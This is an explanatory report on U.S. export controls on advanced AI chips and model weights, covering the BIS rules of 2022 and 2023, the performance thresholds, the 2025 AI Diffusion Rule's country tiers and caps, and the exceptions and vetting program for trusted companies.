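# U.S. export controls on advanced AI chips and cloud access: the rules, the exceptions for trusted companies, and the effect on American competitiveness

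## What do U.S. controls on AI chips restrict?

U.S. export controls on AI chips require companies to get the American government's permission before sending the most powerful computing chips to certain countries and buyers. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. Companies use them in data centers to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a California company, is the leading designer. The main target of the controls is China. They began in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the U.S. Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, first required a license to ship such chips there.

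BIS has changed the rules several times since. In October 2023 it tightened the technical limits and widened the list of countries. In January 2025 it extended the license requirement worldwide, announced four months later that it would not enforce the extension, and withdrew it in November 2026. Exporters now need a license for the country groups that BIS chose in 2023, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. Later rules take most of their terms from the 2022 and 2023 rules.

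### How export control works

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives the executive branch standing power to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both military and civilian uses. In the act, Congress said that the government should use export controls "only after full consideration of the impact on the economy" and should keep checking that they do not harm American technological leadership. Companies that commented on the first chip rule reminded BIS of both passages, and BIS replied that it would review the controls regularly.

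BIS exercises this power through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The EAR include the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has a five-character code and a technical description. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them, so exporters can't avoid the controls by shipping a chip inside a server. For each entry, BIS states which destinations require a license. The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale. It covers exports from the United States, "reexports" from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A German company that bought Nvidia chips lawfully would still need BIS's permission to send them to Shanghai.

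When a chip requires a license, the exporter can ship it only if BIS, deciding together with other departments, approves the application. In practice, the outcome depends mainly on the review policy that BIS announces in advance. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect a refusal, and under a presumption of approval, it should expect a license unless something in the application raises concern. Under case-by-case review, BIS states no default. BIS also grants license exceptions, which let exporters ship without applying if they meet set conditions. In 2022 it left very few of these open for advanced chips, mainly for repairs, software updates and shipments to U.S. government agencies.

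The EAR sort countries into lettered groups. Group D:1 is for countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 for those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 for those under a U.S. arms embargo. A country can be in more than one group. Groups A:5 and A:6 are for allies and partners, which are exempt from the chip restrictions that being in D:1 or D:4 would otherwise bring. China is in D:5, along with Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and others. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, lists them all. The EAR count Hong Kong as part of China, and the chip rules treat Macau like a D:5 country.

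The controls would do little if they covered only goods shipped from the United States. Nvidia designs its chips there, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them in Taiwan, and they can be shipped from Taiwan directly to China. BIS uses the foreign direct product rule to control such chips. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is a direct product of American technology or software.

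In October 2022 BIS wrote a version of this rule for advanced computing, with two tests. First, the chip must meet the technical description in 3A090 and be made using specified American technology, software or equipment. Second, the seller must know, or have reason to know, that the chip is bound for China. Most advanced chips, including Chinese designs, meet the first test because, as Gibson Dunn points out, their makers still depend on at least some American software or tools. BIS also required a license when a Chinese company sends its own advanced chip design abroad for manufacture, if it created the design with certain American software.

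Gibson Dunn writes that BIS's use of rules like this one has arguably run far ahead of its ability to enforce them outside the United States. Compliance therefore depends heavily on manufacturers and distributors abroad policing themselves.

### Why the government chose chips

BIS explained the reasons for the controls in the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It said China was using advanced computing to make military decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate, and to improve autonomous systems for radar, signals intelligence and jamming. It said China was also using supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and AI surveillance to monitor and track its own citizens. As one example, BIS cited TianHe-1A and TianHe-2, two supercomputers that China's National University of Defense Technology had built with American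 processors and that the U.S. government believed were used for nuclear weapons work.

A year later, BIS put more weight on AI models. In its second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it argued that large models trained on advanced chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and improve military planning. It named cyberattacks, unmanned combat systems, automatic target recognition and guidance for hypersonic weapons among the possible uses. Its concern had shifted from supercomputers in weapons laboratories to the capacity to train powerful models anywhere in China.

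BIS requires licenses for chips going to any data center in China, not only military ones, because it concluded that exporters could no longer reliably tell military users from civilian ones. The EAR already restricted sales to military users, but those rules work only if the seller can identify them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to remove the barriers between civilian and defense industry, so any data center there might be used for military work.

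BIS restricted advanced chips as "key gateway items", meaning things that Chinese companies need and that China does not make for itself. Gibson Dunn describes the October 2022 measures as a "chokepoint" strategy, aimed at places in the supply chain where the United States and its allies held a large technical lead. These were chips, the machines that make them, the parts of those machines, and chip design software, all of which BIS restricted in the same package. Chips are also easier to control than finished models. Training an advanced model takes a large cluster of chips, each of which has to pass physically from a seller to a buyer, whereas anyone with a copy of a finished model can send it anywhere instantly.

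The choice reflected a change in how large a lead Washington wanted. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the United States should keep as large a lead over rivals as possible because staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough. BIS later described the chip controls as consistent with that policy.

One commenter disputed this reasoning, arguing that China's military systems run mainly on older, simpler chips made in China, which the controls would barely affect, and that China could probably learn to make better ones, though more slowly and at greater cost. BIS conceded that some weapons do not need the best chips but said that the most advanced weapons do, as do the supercomputers used to design them. Another commenter wrote that the rule had already significantly helped China's own materials suppliers. BIS acknowledged that the restrictions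 might give Chinese companies an opening and asked the public for information about what those companies could make. The "gateway" argument holds only as long as China cannot build a substitute, so it was always going to weaken with time, though the rule texts cannot show how fast.

### Measuring a chip

To restrict "powerful" chips, BIS needed a number that an exporter could work out from a data sheet. The main one is total processing performance, or TPP:

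TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Running an AI model largely involves multiplying big tables of numbers. The basic step is the multiply-accumulate, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of these steps per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheet speeds normally include the 2 already, so in practice one multiplies the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

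Bit length is the precision of the numbers. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length makes the scores comparable. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. Chips can also run faster by skipping zeros in the data, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, but TPP is calculated using only the ordinary, "dense" speed.

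Nvidia's H100, released in 2022 and for some time the standard chip for training large models, performs about 989 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold of 4,800.

The second number, which BIS added in 2023, is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

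A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable die area is the total area, in square millimeters, of the chip's logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. The H100's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of about 19, above the 5.92 threshold for the strictest controls.

BIS added the density test to stop buyers from replacing one forbidden chip with several smaller ones that add up to the same performance. If a manufacturer cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have a TPP of just under 4,000, below the 4,800 threshold. But each would also have only a quarter of the area, so its density would still be about 19, and the density test would restrict it. That test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. If the design were cut into ten,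 each chip would fall below that minimum, but the buyer would have ten times as many chips to power, cool and link together.

| Entry | A chip falls under it if | Default treatment for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090, October 2022 | performance is 4,800 or more, **and** data transfer to other chips is 600 gigabytes per second or more | Presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a, October 2023 | TPP is 4,800 or more, **or** TPP is 1,600 or more with density of 5.92 or more | Presumption of denial for data center chips |
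| 3A090.b, October 2023 | TPP is from 2,400 to below 4,800 with density from 1.6 to below 5.92, **or** TPP is 1,600 or more with density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Data center chips may go under a license exception, after notice to BIS |

### October 2022: the first thresholds

The first version of 3A090 took effect on October 21, 2022, two weeks after BIS released the rule. As the table shows, it covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early form of the TPP measure and could also exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary memory. The second condition, often called the interconnect test, reflects how companies train large models. Thousands of chips share the work and constantly exchange results, so a fast chip with slow links sits idle part of the time.

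The license requirement covered shipments to China, and BIS reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. BIS expected the new entries to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year.

Nvidia's H100 and its predecessor, the A100, met both conditions. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. Judging by these figures, BIS very likely set the thresholds to cover the A100.

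The rule's threshold was close to the specifications of a real product and covered only chips that met both conditions, so it was easy to avoid. Nvidia made two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, describes them as basically identical to the A100 and H100 except for slower links and, on the H800, weaker performance at 64-bit precision. Scientific simulations need 64-bit numbers, but AI training, the use that worried BIS, hardly does. For that use, Chinese customers gave up some communication speed but no raw calculating power. The H800 kept a TPP of about 15,800 and was legal to sell.

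Engineers could recover some of the performance lost to slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, arranged the work among the chips to compensate for the limited bandwidth. The interconnect test was based on the expectation that slow links would cripple a training cluster, but they turned out to be a smaller obstacle.

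A smaller defect in the 2022 text was that it didn't clearly define how to score a chip. Several companies complained that "operations" had no agreed meaning, so two engineers could score the same chip differently. BIS had also defined bit length by the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Many AI chips multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results at 32 bits, so engineers could disagree about which length to use. BIS agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, and in 2023 it based bit length on the numbers going into the multiplication.

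### October 2023: a wider net

BIS received 43 sets of comments on the chip provisions and published its revision in October 2023, effective November 17. BIS wrote that chips below the old limits offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models, so it dropped the interconnect test. A chip now falls under 3A090 if its processing power is high enough, and a less powerful chip can still be covered if its performance density is high enough.

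The A800 and H800 both have a TPP above 4,800, so they became subject to the license requirement as soon as the rule stopped considering the speed of their links, regardless of their density. Officials told reporters that the new density threshold would capture both chips, according to Export Compliance Daily, but it wasn't needed for either. The threshold matters for smaller chips with a lower TPP, which buyers might otherwise combine.

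BIS also divided the entry in two. Paragraph 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, and paragraph 3A090.b covers weaker ones that a well-funded developer could still use to train a large model. BIS created a license exception, Notified Advanced Computing, for the weaker data center chips. An exporter who wants to ship them to China notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days while BIS and other agencies decide whether to object. The exception does not cover military users.

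BIS set looser rules for consumer chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centers falls outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, and above that figure it can use the same notification procedure. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) noted that this affected a small number of high-end gaming chips. Without the exemption, BIS would have had to license video game graphics cards as they grew faster each year.

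Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated the effect of the tighter limits by comparing the most powerful Nvidia chip available in the United States by 2025 with the most powerful one that could have been exported under each set of thresholds. The domestic chip had 3.54 times the TPP of the exportable one under the 2022 limits, and 23.6 times under the limits in the January 2025 rule, which repeated those of 2023. These figures compare theoretical peaks and leave out memory, which often limits how fast a model runs in practice. In December 2024, according to Cleary Gottlieb, BIS added a third paragraph to the entry to cover high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip.

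The 2023 revision also extended the controls to more countries. BIS had seen reports of Chinese companies obtaining chips through other countries, and it worried about diversion, the movement of a legally exported item to someone barred from having it. It expanded the license requirement from China and Macau to every country in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6. This covered much of the Middle East and Central Asia, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. BIS presumes denial for D:5 countries and Macau but generally presumes approval for the rest. An exporter selling to an ordinary Saudi buyer could therefore expect a license but had to apply for it, which let BIS see who was buying.

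### The headquarters rule

An exporter needs a license to send an advanced AI chip anywhere in the world if it knows that the recipient is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or has an ultimate parent company there. BIS added this control in the 2023 text because a list of restricted countries does not stop Chinese companies from buying chips through subsidiaries elsewhere, and it cited credible reports that they were doing so.

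The chip controls depend on who owns the buyer as well as where it is located. In November 2023, a cloud company registered in Ireland, a friendly destination, could buy H100s without a license if its owners were Irish, but not if its parent was in Beijing. BIS said it wanted to keep Chinese companies from "setting up cloud or data servers in other countries" and continuing to train their models there. In countries where a license was already required, Chinese ownership also changes the default from a presumption of approval to a presumption of denial.

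The headquarters rule remains in force. BIS moved part of the requirement into its worldwide rule of January 2025. That May, it announced that it would not enforce the new obligations, which left companies unsure whether the older one had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026) reports BIS guidance that companies with Chinese headquarters remain covered even when they operate elsewhere.

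As first written, the headquarters rule depended on who received the chip and what the seller knew about that company's ownership, and both conditions left room for evasion. In 2023, a Malaysian or Singaporean company with no Chinese parent needed no license, and a seller broke no rule by shipping to a front company it had no reason to suspect. The rule also did not cover Chinese customers who rented time on a chip without taking possession of it. BIS knew about this practice and, in the same document, asked cloud companies what further regulation, such as a duty to verify their customers, might address it.

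## What did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to send the most powerful AI chips to any country. The agency issued it on January 13, 2025, one week before President Biden left office. Companies in 18 close partner countries could keep buying the chips almost freely, most other countries faced a cap on the computing power they could import, and China remained barred from buying them. The rule also extended export controls to AI models.

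BIS never enforced it, and in May 2025, under President Trump, it abandoned the rule.

### The problem its drafters saw

The 2023 headquarters rule did not stop sales by sellers who did not know who owned their customers, and BIS again cited reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, adds that officials worried about Chinese institutions renting chips from overseas cloud companies or building data centers overseas through shell companies. A worldwide license requirement would let BIS learn the buyer and location of each large sale in advance and attach conditions to it.

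BIS was also concerned about the size of the data centers that companies were planning abroad. Its earlier rules covered countries where it thought even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military. In other countries, it worried about clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It expected that by the end of the decade, leading developers would build clusters many times larger than any that existed at the time. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials wanted the United States and its closest allies to keep physical control of the means to develop and run the most capable systems.

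As the think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains, cloud companies tend to build where power is cheap, construction is easy and governments offer incentives, and Washington cannot always rely on those governments. In Malaysia, for example, CSIS used figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis to put data center capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and a projected 3,500 megawatts by 2027. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that.

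The Gulf states had money, ambitious plans for AI and close ties to China. Exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates since 2023, and Washington used that requirement as leverage. After months of negotiation, the Emirati technology company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed Huawei equipment and entered a partnership with Microsoft in return for access to Nvidia chips. The Biden administration considered the deal a success, but the Carnegie Endowment writes that negotiating country by country and deal by deal seemed too slow to repeat widely. Officials wanted standard terms that buyers could read in advance.

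The rule was meant to let chips spread, but mainly to places and companies that Washington trusted. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave as one aim that "the world's AI runs on American rails." BIS also wrote that American developers might need large clusters abroad, and that foreign companies could find beneficial uses of AI that American ones would miss.

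### A license for every destination

The new requirement covered chips in entry 3A090.a and computers containing them. The weaker chips in 3A090.b remained subject to the 2023 country list. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which had covered foreign-made chips bound for certain countries, to those bound for any country. An H100 made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Brazil would now need a BIS license or a license exception.

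BIS then treated countries differently according to how much it trusted them. Commentators call the three groups tiers.

| Group | Members | Treatment of advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | The United States and 18 partners | No license needed for companies based there, if the buyer certifies that it will not pass the chips on to outsiders |
| Tier 2 | Every country not in Tier 1 or Tier 3 | Presumption of approval up to a national cap, then denial, with separate routes for small orders and vetted companies |
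| Tier 3 | Country Group D:5 and Macau | Presumption of denial, as before |

Twelve of the 18 Tier 1 partners were in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.

The Tier 1 exemption depended on ownership as well as location, as the headquarters rule does. A company qualified only if both it and its ultimate parent were headquartered in Tier 1. A data center in Germany with a Polish parent did not qualify, so sellers would have needed a license or another exception to supply it with advanced chips.

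The exceptions would have limited the paperwork created by the worldwide requirement. BIS estimated that it would receive about 800 additional submissions, half the number it had expected from the first chip rule in 2022.

### Why Poland, Israel and Singapore were in Tier 2

BIS gave two criteria for placing a country in Tier 1. Its government needed measures to prevent advanced technology from being diverted, and the country needed an "ecosystem" in which companies would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. BIS did not explain how it applied these criteria to any country, so explanations of individual placements are partly guesswork.

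The list divided existing alliances. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in Tier 2. Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) reported that 10 European Union members were in Tier 1 and 17 in Tier 2. Tier 2 included every country that had joined the EU since 2004. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis from a Polish foreign policy institute, also points to this pattern. The other four EU members in Tier 2 were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

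CSIS suggests that, besides friendly relations, the United States unofficially looked for export controls and enforcement that closely matched its own. U.S. officials may have doubted whether some dependable allies had the staff and institutions to police the resale of chips. On this reading, Poland and the Baltic states fell short because chips might be diverted through them, even though they strongly support American security policy. The same explanation fits Singapore, since CSIS writes that officials had also flagged close partners in Southeast Asia as diversion risks.

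For other countries, CSIS cites India's tradition of nonalignment and Switzerland's tradition of neutrality, and notes that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are outside the West's intelligence-sharing arrangements. None of these explanations fits Israel well.

Within days, Poland's embassy asked Washington to explain the country's placement, according to the Polish news agency PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). Dariusz Standerski, Poland's deputy minister of digital affairs, later said that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason. GrayCyan's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions* reports that he thought Poland had a good chance of moving up under Trump.

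Arguably, BIS also misjudged these countries by its own criteria. *Trump Should Support European AI Allies*, published by CEPA, a think tank that works on European security, argued that Poland and the Baltic states already belonged to the key export control systems and had committed to preventing diversion. But membership alone does not show how well a country enforces its rules, and BIS published nothing that would let an outsider compare Poland's enforcement with, say, Spain's. The European Commission objected to the split as a whole, saying that Washington should see the EU as an "economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk."

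### The cap on Tier 2 countries

BIS gave each Tier 2 country the same allocation, 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. Dividing by the TPP of one H100 gives the number of chips:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s

CSIS estimated that this many H100s would cost about $1.25 billion. It also reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on roughly 25,000 A100s. At 4,992 TPP each, those chips total about 125 million TPP, so the allocation was more than six times as large. But each country's allocation had to serve every company, university and government office there that had no other way to get the chips, and India, with 1.4 billion people, got the same amount as Luxembourg.

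The allocation limited the total installed over the three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more, unless BIS raised the limit. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting. Purchases by vetted companies and small orders (up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer) had separate limits and did not count toward the national allocation.

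To sell under the cap, an exporter had to file a separate application for each country, state the total TPP of the order and attach a purchase order or similar contract. BIS asked for the contract so that companies could not reserve part of a country's allocation without a real buyer. The license would normally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS planned to publish a running total of the TPP licensed for each country on its website.

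Suppose BIS had already licensed 40,000 H100s for a country, or 632 million TPP. An application for another 8,000 would bring the total to about 758 million, still under the cap, so BIS would presume approval. If another exporter then applied to send 5,000 more, only 2,000 would fit under the cap. Once a country reached its allocation, BIS would review further applications under a "policy of denial," so even a hospital with an obviously harmless purpose could expect a refusal if its order was too large for the small-order exception.

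A government could get up to twice the allocation, about 100,000 H100s, by giving Washington assurances about how it would protect the chips. The White House said such agreements would bring the country's export controls, clean energy policy and technology security into line with those of the United States. The rule's list of countries with such agreements was empty when BIS published it.

Because BIS set the cap in TPP, the number of chips it allowed would have fallen as chips improved. CSIS calculated that 50,000 H100s were equivalent to about 22,000 Nvidia B200s or 13,000 of the later GB300s. The computing power allowed would have stayed the same, although CSIS describes the cap as shrinking. But a capped country would have fallen further behind the United States and Tier 1, where companies could go on building larger clusters.

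The cap was an improvement for buyers in the Gulf and Central Asia. Exporters had already needed a license to send them any advanced chip, and now they could use the small-order exception or apply under a published allocation. The cap was a new restriction for companies in Poland, India, Singapore and Malaysia, which had been able to buy without a license. CSIS expected Malaysia to lose the most because it had so much data center capacity under construction.

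### The control on model weights

The rule also created a new entry on the control list, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it responds. Training a model takes thousands of chips and months of work, but ordinary computer equipment is enough to copy its weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model indefinitely and more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

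The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations (individual calculations) if the developer had not published the weights. BIS chose training computation as a stand-in for ability because models of a given design generally perform better when trained with more of it. BIS said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

BIS showed how to count operations using a very simple model, a single layer with N weights. Processing one piece of training data takes 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. Working backward through the layer to correct the weights takes another 4N. For D pieces of data, the total is:

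Training operations = 6 × N × D

Developers use the same formula as an approximation for large language models, where D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model is trained on. A model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

BIS also tried to stop companies from avoiding the threshold by using a large model to write training data for a smaller one. If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations used to train it counted too.

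No existing model met the threshold in January 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment. BIS set it that high because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. BIS expected the next generation of models to make weapons development and cyberattacks significantly easier.

BIS would apply a presumption of denial when companies based outside Tier 1 sought a license to receive controlled weights, arguing that a single leak could be permanent. Companies based in Tier 1 could hold the weights without a license at home, and in Tier 2 countries if they met strict security conditions. These included keeping the weights on dedicated devices, vetting staff, and limiting how fast data could leave the system to prevent anyone from gradually copying the model. BIS did not restrict using a model through an app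 or programming interface, so a customer in Warsaw or Jakarta could still send questions to a model whose weights stayed in the United States.

The control also covered foreign models. If a company in France trained a model above the threshold on controlled chips, the EAR applied to the weights even if no American had worked on them.

The rule did not control models whose weights had been published. BIS knew of no published model above the threshold and judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Independent researchers use open models to study safety, and small companies build products on them, such as translation software. BIS also exempted any unpublished model that needed less training than would be required to match the best published one, since nobody would have reason to steal it. The effective threshold would therefore rise as open models improved.

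CSIS argued that this exemption might encourage open development, where Chinese companies such as DeepSeek were already prominent, and so strengthen China, which the rule was meant to hold back. A developer in a Tier 2 country that trained a powerful model on American chips could escape the license requirement by publishing the model.

The chip cap also would not necessarily have kept Tier 2 countries below the weight threshold. BIS said the cap would let them develop any model "short of the frontier," but 50,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. Real training runs take perhaps two or three times as long, so a country that put its whole allocation into one cluster could still have reached the threshold within months. The cap would have kept Tier 2 countries behind only if they divided their chips among many users, or if leading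 developers moved well beyond 10^26 operations.

### The timetable

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Diffusion Rule as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the public has commented on it. It took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, two days later. Exporters had 120 days to prepare, until May 15, which was also the deadline for comments. The docket lists 67 comments (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Chips already in transit on May 15 remained under the old rules if they arrived by June 16.

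Some provisions applied sooner. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, companies could use the new license exceptions immediately, and licensed exports would count toward each country's allocation from January 1, 2025. The most demanding security requirements, which covered data center protection, cybersecurity and staff vetting, were due on January 15, 2026, a year after publication.

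Neither deadline took practical effect, and no Tier 2 country had its imports cut off for reaching the cap. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its enforcement officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, including the license requirements due to begin on May 15, and promised to replace it. BIS also said it would formalize the withdrawal with a notice in the Federal Register.

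## Which exceptions did trusted companies get?

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, most buyers of advanced AI chips would not have needed an individual license. Small buyers, hardware manufacturers and companies based in Tier 1 could use license exceptions if they met the published conditions. A company that wanted to fill large data centers outside Tier 1 could ask BIS to vet it in advance. If BIS approved it as a validated end user (VEU), exporters could ship to it without applying for a license each time.

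### The license exceptions

Companies based in Tier 1 could buy chips for use there under an exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The buyer signed one certificate, which also covered later shipments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the buyer had to promise not to pass the chips to any company outside Tier 1 or to users barred by the EAR, and not to rent them to customers from outside Tier 1 to train models covered by the rule's control on weights. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

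The most useful exception for Tier 2 buyers was Low Processing Performance (LPP), which allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s. BIS considered this well below what a developer would need to train a leading model, and the arithmetic supports it. Even running nonstop at theoretical peak, 1,700 H100s would take almost two years to perform 10^26 operations.

BIS counted all of a corporate group's purchases together, so a company could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. It excluded sales through distributors, which are harder to trace. The buyer had to certify that it was still under the limit, and the seller had to send BIS the certificate within 30 days of shipping. For orders of about 200 H100s or more, the seller had to notify BIS before shipping. BIS would have had a record of these sales, but it would have relied on buyers to be honest about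 who owned their companies. A Chinese company with front companies in several countries could have tried to collect 1,700 chips a year through each one.

The Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception was for companies that develop, produce or store the hardware. A server factory in Mexico, for example, could have received thousands of Nvidia chips to install in computers without using any of Mexico's national allocation. It could not use the chips to train AI models, and its products had to be for customers outside Country Group D:5 and Macau. It also had to track how many chips entered and left, and update the count at least every six months. BIS limited the exception to private companies, so a manufacturer controlled by a foreign government did not qualify.

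The rule kept two existing exceptions. Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), created in 2023, let exporters send weaker data center chips and powerful gaming chips to China and other D:5 countries after giving notice. Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA) covered the same chips and required no notice, but excluded D:5 countries, Macau and companies based there. BIS extended ACA from groups D:1 and D:4 to the rest of the world. Without that extension, the worldwide license requirement would have applied to high-end gaming cards bound for Poland or Brazil.

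BIS also asked exporters using NAC for more information, including the chip's memory bandwidth and whether the buyer would combine the chips into a cluster. Reviewers would check whether a chip exceeded 2,800 TPP or 1,000 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. BIS expected the new criteria to speed up reviews and let it approve more shipments at the first stage.

### Two kinds of validated end user

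BIS already had a general Validated End-User (VEU) program, which let exporters ship certain items to vetted companies in China and India. The approved sites included the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*. In October 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the program to data centers. Data centers in countries covered by the 2023 license requirement, such as Saudi Arabia, could now apply for a standing approval, but those in D:5 countries could not.

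Three months later, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS divided the data center program in two.

| | Universal VEU | National VEU |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Tier 1 | Companies based anywhere except D:5 countries and Macau |
| Where the approval applied | Every country except D:5 countries and Macau | One country |
| Limit on computing power | Maximum shares of the company's total that it could place abroad | A ceiling for each company in each country |
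| Conditions for approval | Only the published guidelines | The guidelines, plus any conditions BIS added for that country |
| Customers | No list required | A list with the application and twice a year afterward |

A Universal VEU needed only one approval, but it had to tell BIS about each new data center 180 days before any chips went there. BIS could also require a license or set new conditions before the company entered another country.

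### How a company would have qualified

An Indian cloud company that wanted 30,000 H100s for a data center in Mumbai would have had good reason to seek National VEU status, because the order would have been far larger than LPP allowed and more than half of India's national allocation.

The owner of the chips had to file the application. If another company operated them, that company needed its own approval, and any other businesses involved in running the site had to give written assurances. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* listed the information applicants had to provide. The Indian company would have had to describe its dealings with governments and militaries in D:5 countries, its plan for keeping prohibited equipment out, and its training in export controls. It would also have had to list its current and potential customers, unless the law prevented it.

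A National VEU applicant had to explain how it would verify that the chips stayed in the approved country. BIS gave the example of measuring "ping times," the time a signal takes to travel to a nearby secure server and back. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is close to the server. Network congestion can slow the reply even if the chip hasn't moved.

The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State would then review the application. BIS said it would decide complete Universal VEU applications within 30 days. The Indian company's application could also have depended on its government. One part of the rule allowed the U.S. government to seek assurances from India before approving a National VEU, while another made an agreement between the two governments a condition of eligibility. The company might therefore have met every technical requirement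 and still failed to qualify. A refusal would not have made it worse off, because BIS specified that exporters could still apply for individual licenses to supply a rejected applicant.

BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, which contains the guidelines for both kinds of VEU, begins with the company's owners and business partners. The company, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties, including joint research projects, to the foreign military and intelligence organizations that the EAR restrict. The company had to report any stake held by an investor from a D:5 country or Macau. If its shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 stock exchange, it could leave out holdings below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. BIS would judge the risk of foreign influence partly by the standards that the U.S. government uses for contractors handling classified information.

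Even if the company was not American, it also had to follow American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology. These conditions would have affected its business far beyond the data center in Mumbai.

The data center had to meet security requirements associated with FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the U.S. government's security program for cloud services. An accredited outside assessor had to certify this every year. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. The company also needed procedures to prevent anyone from seizing the chips, and ways to detect tampering with hardware and software.

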